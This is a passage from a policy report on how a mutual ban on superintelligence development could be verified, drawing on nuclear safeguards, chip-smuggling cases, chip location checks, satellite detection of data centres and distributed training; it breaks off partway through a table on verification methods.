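China is building a separate supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes processors for Huawei. Export controls prevent ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so SMIC has relied on older lithography machines that must expose the finest layers several times. This takes longer and spoils more chips.

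By June 2026, Huawei and a smaller company, Cambricon, were on course to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of it. Huawei has brought its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027 and plans yearly upgrades until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Huawei's output is still far below Nvidia's, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* by the research group Epoch AI (November 2026).

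Memory is the main bottleneck. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, but Huawei was selling chips with its own HBM and had not named the manufacturer. To cross-check the number of Ascend chips against memory supplies, inspectors would need to know where this HBM came from, because an old stockpile will run out, whereas a new production line could supply memory for more chips every year.

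Huawei has also obtained processors from TSMC, allegedly using front companies to buy more than two million of them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If so, TSMC's production count could have been accurate even though the customer's name was false. Inspectors at a chip plant would therefore have to investigate who ordered the chips as well as how many left the plant.

A mutual ban would need American inspectors, or others whom Washington trusts, inside SMIC's plants and wherever Huawei packages its chips. China could cheat by understating the output of a declared factory, without building a secret one. This would be easier where many processors fail and the failure rate changes from month to month, because inspectors would have no stable figure to compare with the plant's reports.

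American export controls have held back Chinese chip production, which limits the number of chips that inspectors would have to find. But the controls have also given China a strong reason to develop a supply chain without foreign companies, whose sales records inspectors could otherwise compare with China's declarations.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced a similar task for decades. As Baker explains, nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of the right material is the hardest step in making a bomb. States report how much they have and where, and inspectors check the reports with their own measurements.

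The IAEA's yardstick is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg. To check whether that much has disappeared, inspectors draw up a balance for each plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In practice, the result is never zero, even when nobody has taken anything, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact. A large reprocessing plant might extract 8,000 kg of plutonium from used reactor fuel each year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

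That error could hide a large theft. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and inspectors set their alarm threshold so that a plant with no theft would trigger it 5% of the time. The threshold would be about 130 kg, and a thief would have to take about 260 kg for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, they would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plant's yearly throughput.

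A monthly balance helps because the plant handles only about 670 kg a month, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But if the same faulty scale causes the error each month, the errors add up to 80 kg over the year. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone has opened a container even when weighing cannot show that anything is missing.

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium. They come in whole numbers, so an inspector who finds 99,984 chips where the owner declared 100,000 knows that exactly 16 are missing. Each chip can also carry a serial number and a secret cryptographic key, so inspectors can tell which ones are missing, whereas one kilogram of plutonium is hard to distinguish from another.

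Finding chips after they disappear is much harder. Baker points out that plutonium is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive. A detector at a gate or border can pick up its radiation, but a chip that is switched off emits nothing and looks to a customs officer like any other piece of electronics.

Nobody has set a significant quantity for chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest with its limit of 16 H100s, which would take two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. About 390 could do it in a month. The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, is based on the physics of bombs and hardly changes, but the one for chips would shrink as algorithms improved.

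### How many chips to check

Inspectors can often detect a loss without examining every chip. Suppose a data centre declares *N* chips, *d* of them are missing, and inspectors check *n* entries in the register at random. Each missing chip has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them stay out is therefore about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If β is the risk of missing the loss that inspectors are willing to accept, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for *n*:

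*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

The table shows the results for 100,000 declared chips and a 5% risk of missing the loss.

| Chips missing | Chips to check | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 16 | about 17,000 | 17% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

A small team could check 300 chips in a few days, but checking 17,000 would be a major operation. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the total stock. If a country declared 10 million chips, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks to detect a loss of 1,000, and about 1.7 million to detect a loss of 16.

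The formula assumes that the owner cannot replace missing chips after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen to check. Otherwise, an owner with two data centres might move the same chips back and forth between them. Inspectors can prevent this by sealing the racks before they choose, or by visiting both sites at once.

It also assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake. If the owner replaces missing chips with dummies and each check detects a dummy only half the time, the number of checks roughly doubles, to 600 for a loss of 1,000 chips and 34,000 for a loss of 16. Inspectors would therefore need to switch a chip on and test it, as well as read its label.

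Honest owners also have chips that fail and must be removed. If 2% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre fail each year, 2,000 will leave for repair or disposal, many times more than the 16 that inspectors might be looking for. Inspectors need a record of each removal that they can verify, and they need to see the broken chips.

A balance for chips compares the number a company has acquired with the number found at its sites. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. About 50,000 were therefore unaccounted for, though some may have been in storage or at other legitimate locations.

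So many processors were missing that an inspector who picked seven at random from the import list would have had a 96% chance of choosing at least one that was not there. Anyone with the list and access to the buildings can easily detect a loss of this size. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each exported chip should be, however many times it changes hands.

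### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The best evidence on how controls on chips fail comes from American export restrictions. Since October 2022, the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips without a licence. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the computing capacity of about 660,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

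Epoch combined two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that went missing outside China. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It also raised the total to account for undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of all diverted chips had been detected, partly because investigators detect similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

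The other estimate starts with the sellers in China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year, using journalists' interviews with dealers, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This gave a median of 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent because a few cases appear in both. The least certain input is the share of smuggling that was discovered, which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The estimated number of diverted chips varies eightfold across that range.

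*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that people linked to China could smuggle about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they tried to do so on a large scale, with a range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch's central estimate for that year is 280,000 chips, about 50 times the forecast and above the top of its range. Anyone who designs a tracking system for a ban should therefore be cautious about predictions of how many chips will be smuggled.

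The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and others with diverting servers to China. According to Epoch, the indictment describes $2.5 billion in sales to a front company that could not have used or even stored so many servers. It traces $510 million worth of them to China in April and May 2025. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

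A new indictment, made public on 8 December 2026, alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Epoch had listed Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, which together make up most of its total of 280,000. If the two cases overlap, Epoch counted some chips twice.

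Export paperwork can also be forged. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to falsify documents for exports of AI servers to China. They included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). A chip registry that relied on companies' own reports would be open to the same kind of fraud.

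Nvidia has changed its public position on chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of the company's newer systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was taking place.

### Asking a chip where it is

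If each chip could report its own location, inspectors could check all 100,000 chips in a data centre without visiting it. In the leading method, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China.

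A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away than it is, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. Satellite navigation would be less suitable because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach inside a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The method depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location, for example by having another device near the server answer in its place. Ordinary smugglers might not be able to extract a key, but a government with good laboratories might, and governments are the most dangerous potential cheats under a ban.

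Chips can respond to timing checks only when they are switched on and connected. The checks therefore reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. American authorities have used a cruder method at that stage, secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

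CSET compared five kinds of location check and found only timing checks and physical inspections secure enough. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. CSET still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results, and warns that timing checks have serious weaknesses that policymakers have not considered enough.

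*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, whereas CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

American law does not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure the authorities can tell whether advanced chips have been diverted. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including timing checks and periodic audits. Rehman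 (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly questioned whether the technology is ready, calling the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

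A ban on superintelligence would need much more than this act provides. The act covers chips that companies send abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about chips in American data centres. It is also designed to show which country a chip is in, while inspectors under a ban would need to know which building. If someone moved a chip from a declared data centre near Beijing to a warehouse 50 km away, a round trip at the speed of light would take only a third of a millisecond longer, and normal internet delays can easily vary by more than that.

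Inspectors could solve part of this problem by putting the trusted server inside the data centre. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems exchange regular signals to confirm that they are still together. Removing a few machines would interrupt the signals, but moving the whole group together would not, so inspectors would still have to visit occasionally to confirm where the group was.

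### What smuggling shows about a mutual ban

China never agreed to the export controls. Epoch points out that selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there could advertise openly and the police had no reason to stop them. Under a mutual ban, China would have promised to register the same chips. A private smuggler would have to hide from the Chinese authorities as well as the American ones, and a large undeclared stock would put China in breach of the treaty.

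Enforcement has also been weak. According to Avellar, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency responsible for export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. It has to rely largely on tips, trade data and occasional checks abroad. No inspectors register chips as they leave the packaging plant. The smuggling figures therefore do not show how many chips would escape a system that followed each one from the start.

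But a government that cheated could be harder to catch than the smugglers. Journalists found dealers in China because the dealers needed customers. A government running a secret project would not advertise, and it could order customs officers to ignore shipments or a chip plant to falsify its records. The export-control cases involve people who wanted to make money, so they provide little evidence of how well a government could hide chips if it thought its security depended on them.

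Even a large reduction in chip smuggling might not be enough to enforce a strict compute limit. If a mutual ban let through only 1% as many chips as smugglers took to China by the end of 2025, that would be 6,600 H100-equivalents. A single project with all of them could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in less than two days, though 10^27 FLOP would take it almost five years.

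Avellar suggests that export controls could serve as a trial of the tracking methods a future agreement would need. The controls could test the technology and show how often it raises false alarms. They would be a poorer test of cooperation, because American officials can check exported chips without letting Chinese inspectors into any American data centre.

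## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly building plants to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010). Iraq had promised to put all its nuclear material under inspection, but in practice the inspectors could go only to certain points in declared facilities and learned little about the rest of the country.

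Foreign intelligence services missed most of the programme too. Hirsch (2004) recalls pre-war estimates that Iraq would need at least four or five years to make enough material for a bomb, but the programme turned out to be far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. The enrichment plant at Tarmiya used an electromagnetic method that needs a great deal of electricity. Analysts thought the method was obsolete and did not recognise the site as an enrichment plant.

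After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Over six years they carried out more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites, interviewed hundreds of people and used satellite images from other governments, according to the IAEA. Iraq still resisted, and in September 1991 it held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after they found key documents. It took a military defeat to give inspectors this much access, so a superintelligence ban between undefeated rivals could not count on similar access.

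### The Additional Protocol

For other countries, the IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. According to Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the older system mainly verified nuclear material that states had declared. A state that accepts the Protocol must also report related research, manufacturing and exports. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can ask to visit other places if they find inconsistencies. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and have a laboratory check the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium.

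By June 2025 the Protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. The Protocol has made the agency's conclusions better informed and more cautious. In 2024, 137 states had both the Protocol and a full inspection agreement. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had anything else. Most of these states have never aroused much suspicion, so even with cooperation it can take years to conclude that a country is hiding nothing.

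The Protocol has exposed some undeclared work. South Korea disclosed small enrichment experiments in 2004, soon after the Protocol took effect there. The IAEA began investigating Iran in 2002, after others had revealed undeclared facilities there, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2021). Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. In that period, inspectors took samples at a warehouse near Tehran that Israel had publicly named, and laboratory analysis found particles of processed uranium that Iran had never declared. The Protocol gave inspectors access to the warehouse, but they knew to look there because of foreign intelligence.

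The IAEA was still trying to account for such material in 2025, according to a report to its board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency's director general has said that it cannot give an assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps to settle the outstanding questions.

A superintelligence ban could copy parts of this system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors compare data centres with their building plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms full of chips. That would cover a case like Iraq, where the secret work was next door. For sites elsewhere, inspectors would need the right to visit places not on the register, and somebody would have to tell them which places to visit.

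### What a data centre gives away

A data centre is easier to see than a modern enrichment plant but harder to identify. Modern enrichment plants separate heavier uranium atoms from lighter ones in fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. Such a plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building and uses little power. Large data centres need far more power, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW, roughly what a small city uses.

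| Trace | Centrifuge enrichment plant | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat | Little | Very large, with cooling equipment outside the building |
| Residue | Uranium particles that can survive cleaning | None |
| Special supplies | Uranium and centrifuge parts, which few buyers need | AI chips, plus generators, chillers and switches with many other buyers |
| Innocent lookalikes | Few, nearly all known to inspectors | Thousands of ordinary data centres |
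| After the equipment has gone | Contamination may remain | An empty building with a large power supply |

The lack of residue matters most when an inspection comes late. Inspectors found uranium in the warehouse near Tehran even though Iran had emptied it before they took their samples. If somebody had removed 10,000 chips from a building, inspectors might see that it once held computers, but they could not use swabs to find out what those computers had trained.

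Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features by which analysts recognise data centres on satellite images: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. By counting and measuring the fans, Epoch can also estimate how much power the computers use. It estimated the cooling capacity of one building at a Google site in Nebraska at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

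The search for a data centre usually starts with a tip. Epoch learned from news reports that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, looked for freshly cleared land there, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. An undeclared data centre would have no press coverage or public permits, so analysts might have to search a whole country.

Company announcements are a poor substitute for satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with their owners' statements and found discrepancies. It considered only data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings that lack obvious features.

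Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image showing the cooling systems and substations of a large Texas data centre running. The site was a bitcoin mine, which illustrates Jerry Kaplan's objection that a hot building full of computers may have nothing to do with AI.

### How much of the world's hardware anyone can locate

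Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a data centre must be to escape each method of detection. They began with Epoch AI's estimate that the world had 20.2 million AI chips. The figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.

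Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the buyers, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million with no known owner. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

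The bound depends on sales data, which can be wrong about where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so some of them may still be counted under the foreign company that first bought them. A company recorded as owning a million chips could also have moved some of them to a building nobody knows about.

Location is much harder to establish than ownership. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate of this share for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% chance that the true share lies between 30% and 79%.

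The other 54% is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI is a small research group that uses mostly public sources and gives priority to the largest sites. The 96 data centres on its list in November 2026 averaged nearly 160 MW of computing equipment each. Governments taking part in a ban would start with declarations from the owners and could demand sales records. But most of the sites on Epoch's list belong to companies that make no secret of them, so its progress is little evidence of how well anyone could find a site whose owner was hiding it.

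### Why detection weakens near 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten find that, without deliberate concealment, data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need roughly 10 MW. Below that, the chance of detection drops sharply. The table lists the evidence available to each method.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from above | Others that use as much power | People who might talk |
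|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Large halls, rows of cooling units, generators, usually a substation | The largest data centres and some heavy industry | Builders, suppliers, power engineers and a large staff |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that look too big for the building | Hundreds of data centres, bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills | Fewer builders and suppliers, and a smaller staff |
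| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges | A small team and its suppliers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it all fits in a 12-metre container | Ordinary businesses, in the millions | A handful |

Data centres become harder to detect by satellite near 10 MW because smaller ones can use less distinctive cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so tall towers next to such a small building look unusual. A 1 MW data centre can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a 0.1 MW one needs only ordinary air conditioning.

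Even a large data centre can lack the usual signs. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

Power records can help investigators find a data centre because, unlike an office, it uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, but they would have many other sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and the American government has counted 137 bitcoin-mining sites in the United States alone. Investigators could visit a few hundred such sites, but if the threshold were 1 MW, they would have to rule out thousands of data centres and every large hospital. The records also belong to power companies, which in an uncooperative state may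 answer to the government that is cheating, and they do not show electricity that an owner generates on site.

Informants can expose a data centre whatever its cooling or electricity use, but a small site has fewer staff who might inform. Repair rates give a rough idea of how staffing needs vary with size. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, hardware failed about once for every 50,000 hours of chip use, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour and need technicians around the clock. A site with 10,000 chips would have a fault every five hours, and one with 1,000 every two days. A site with 100 chips would have a fault about every three weeks, so a couple of trusted engineers could look after it.

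The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it rests on one program for classifying satellite images, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). A program that catches half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also contained no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might begin to fail anywhere in that range.

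Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. They did not investigate active concealment in depth, and they consider its effects very uncertain. They tentatively think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that underwater sites are an unlikely alternative to sites on land, because large training runs need constant repairs by hand.

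Combining methods should help, since a data centre that looks like a warehouse may still use as much electricity as a factory. If inspectors track all new chips from the point of manufacture, as a ban would require, they need to find the undeclared chips only once, because the hidden stock could only shrink.

### What a hidden stock could do

Aaron Scher, lead author of the 2025 draft agreement, has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but he stressed that nobody knows. The world total is about 20 million, so his guess implies that inspectors would find between 97.5% and 99.95% of all capacity. That seems optimistic given that smugglers may have taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China, although most present owners of those chips have no reason to hide them from their own government.

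The harm that undeclared chips could do depends on how fast they work. The earlier estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP assumed that they ran at full speed. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A more realistic rate is 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which gives

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

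Sixteen chips together perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the times for larger numbers of chips.

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
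| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

At the bottom of Scher's range, a hidden project could exceed the strictest proposed limit in three days but would need eight years to reach the loosest. In two months it could match the computation used to train GPT-4, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and in just over six months it could match GPT-5's. At the top of the range, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in two months. However, 500,000 H100s in one place would draw about 650 MW, making the site one of the largest AI data centres in the world.

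These times could be shorter or longer. Developers now often train in a less precise number format in which an H100 works twice as fast, which would halve the times. But the table covers only one final training run on chips that do nothing else, and a real project would also need chips for experiments and for running its models.

Very long runs make little sense, because a project that starts later with better methods can overtake them. Rahman uses a simple formula for the longest sensible run:

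*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At recent rates *T* is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a ban would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment. The terms then add up to 0.49, and *T* is about two years.

With a two-year time limit, a cheat would need about 39 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, 390 to reach 10^25 and 39,000 to reach 10^27. The 39,000 chips would draw about 50 MW, well above the level at which satellites begin to miss data centres, whereas 39 chips would use about as much power as a small supermarket. National technical means could therefore help to enforce the limit of 10^27 FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose. Enforcing the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would instead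 depend on chip records and informants.

Violating the lower limit would also matter less. A training run just over 10^24 FLOP would use a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. A hidden project would have to go far beyond the limit to overtake existing models, unless it had much better algorithms.

### Training spread over many small sites

So far the calculation has assumed that the hidden chips work together in one place. Ordinary training requires this, because the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step, over links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Newer methods need much less communication. In one family, called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that when a group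 of developers trained the model INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits this, but the rule is hard to enforce because each site may stay below the 16-chip limit and look legal by itself. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate what such a network could do in about two years over an ordinary internet connection.

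| Size of run | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Computation that would give equal quality in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

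Two small sites would be enough to break the draft's limit. Beyond that, spreading training across small sites soon becomes inefficient. The copies of the model drift apart between updates, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. A small site also lacks the memory for a very large model, so the network trains a small one for far longer than is efficient. Tripling the budget from $31 million to $91 million improves the result by only about a fifth. Spreading chips out is therefore a serious threat to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but with current methods it is a poor way to reach 10^27.

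The results for small runs are also the most reliable. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the compute required for the first row. For the last row, Rahman had to extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to networks with thousands of sites. Rahman also assumes that the cheat has enough good training data and can operate undetected for two years. Better methods, which Google and others are actively researching, could make the estimates too low.

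Some critics think distributed training makes it hopeless to control computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses Mueller's argument that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all computers on a network. The paper concedes that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman's figures suggest that runs near 10^24 FLOP already are, but that the largest runs still need either a conspicuous data centre or thousands of sites.

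Rahman rates several ways to detect or prevent such a network, separately for private groups and for states.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
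| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

If each site had only a tenth of the internet speed that Rahman assumes, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But a government would have to impose such speeds on the whole population, and one that wanted to cheat could exempt itself. Monitoring traffic does not work well because the sites send less data than many households, and most internet traffic is encrypted. If cloud companies own the chips, they could compare which machines exchange data, although *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that this would require rivals to share information about their customers.

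The limit on memory closes a gap in the draft's definition of a cluster. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, so a site full of them could stay under the speed limit while holding a much larger model than 16 H100s could. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore changed the definition so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI said the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's full report, published a month later, puts the increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. In both estimates, secret training would need about five times as many sites.

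A network with more sites is more likely to be discovered. Suppose each site has an independent 1% chance of exposure during the run, perhaps because a technician reports it. The chance that at least one site is exposed is then 2% for a network of two sites, 29% for 34 sites and 82% for 170 sites. MIRI is confident that somebody would talk, but it assumes a network of tens of thousands of sites, far more than any of these runs would need according to Rahman's simulator.

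Finding one site would not necessarily stop the training run, because some newer training methods keep working when a site drops out. Rahman recommends that inspectors first try to map the network and then visit many sites at once.

None of the measures rates "high" against a state. A private group that spent $441 million on chips, buildings and staff would make purchases that financial investigators could trace. A government could draw the same sum from a secret budget, use chips it already owned, and staff the sites with people who risk prison if they talk.

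## Checking what known chips are used for

Even if inspectors found every large group of chips, they would still need to know what the chips were doing. A missile silo has one purpose, so an analyst can learn most of what matters from a satellite image of it. An AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to train a prohibited model in the afternoon, and it looks the same throughout. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the strictest proposed training limit, 10^24 FLOP, in about seven hours, and an inspector who came once a month would probably miss the training run.

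Training and inference also use much the same arithmetic, but training adds two steps. The chips work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then share these adjustments with other chips working on the same run. Most verification methods look for traces of one of these steps. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What inspectors see | What it can show | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
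|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Almost no power use | The chips are doing nothing | All the services those chips provide | Usable now |
| Resident inspectors | Equipment, cables and people | Nobody has moved or rewired the chips | Foreign staff at every site | Usable now |
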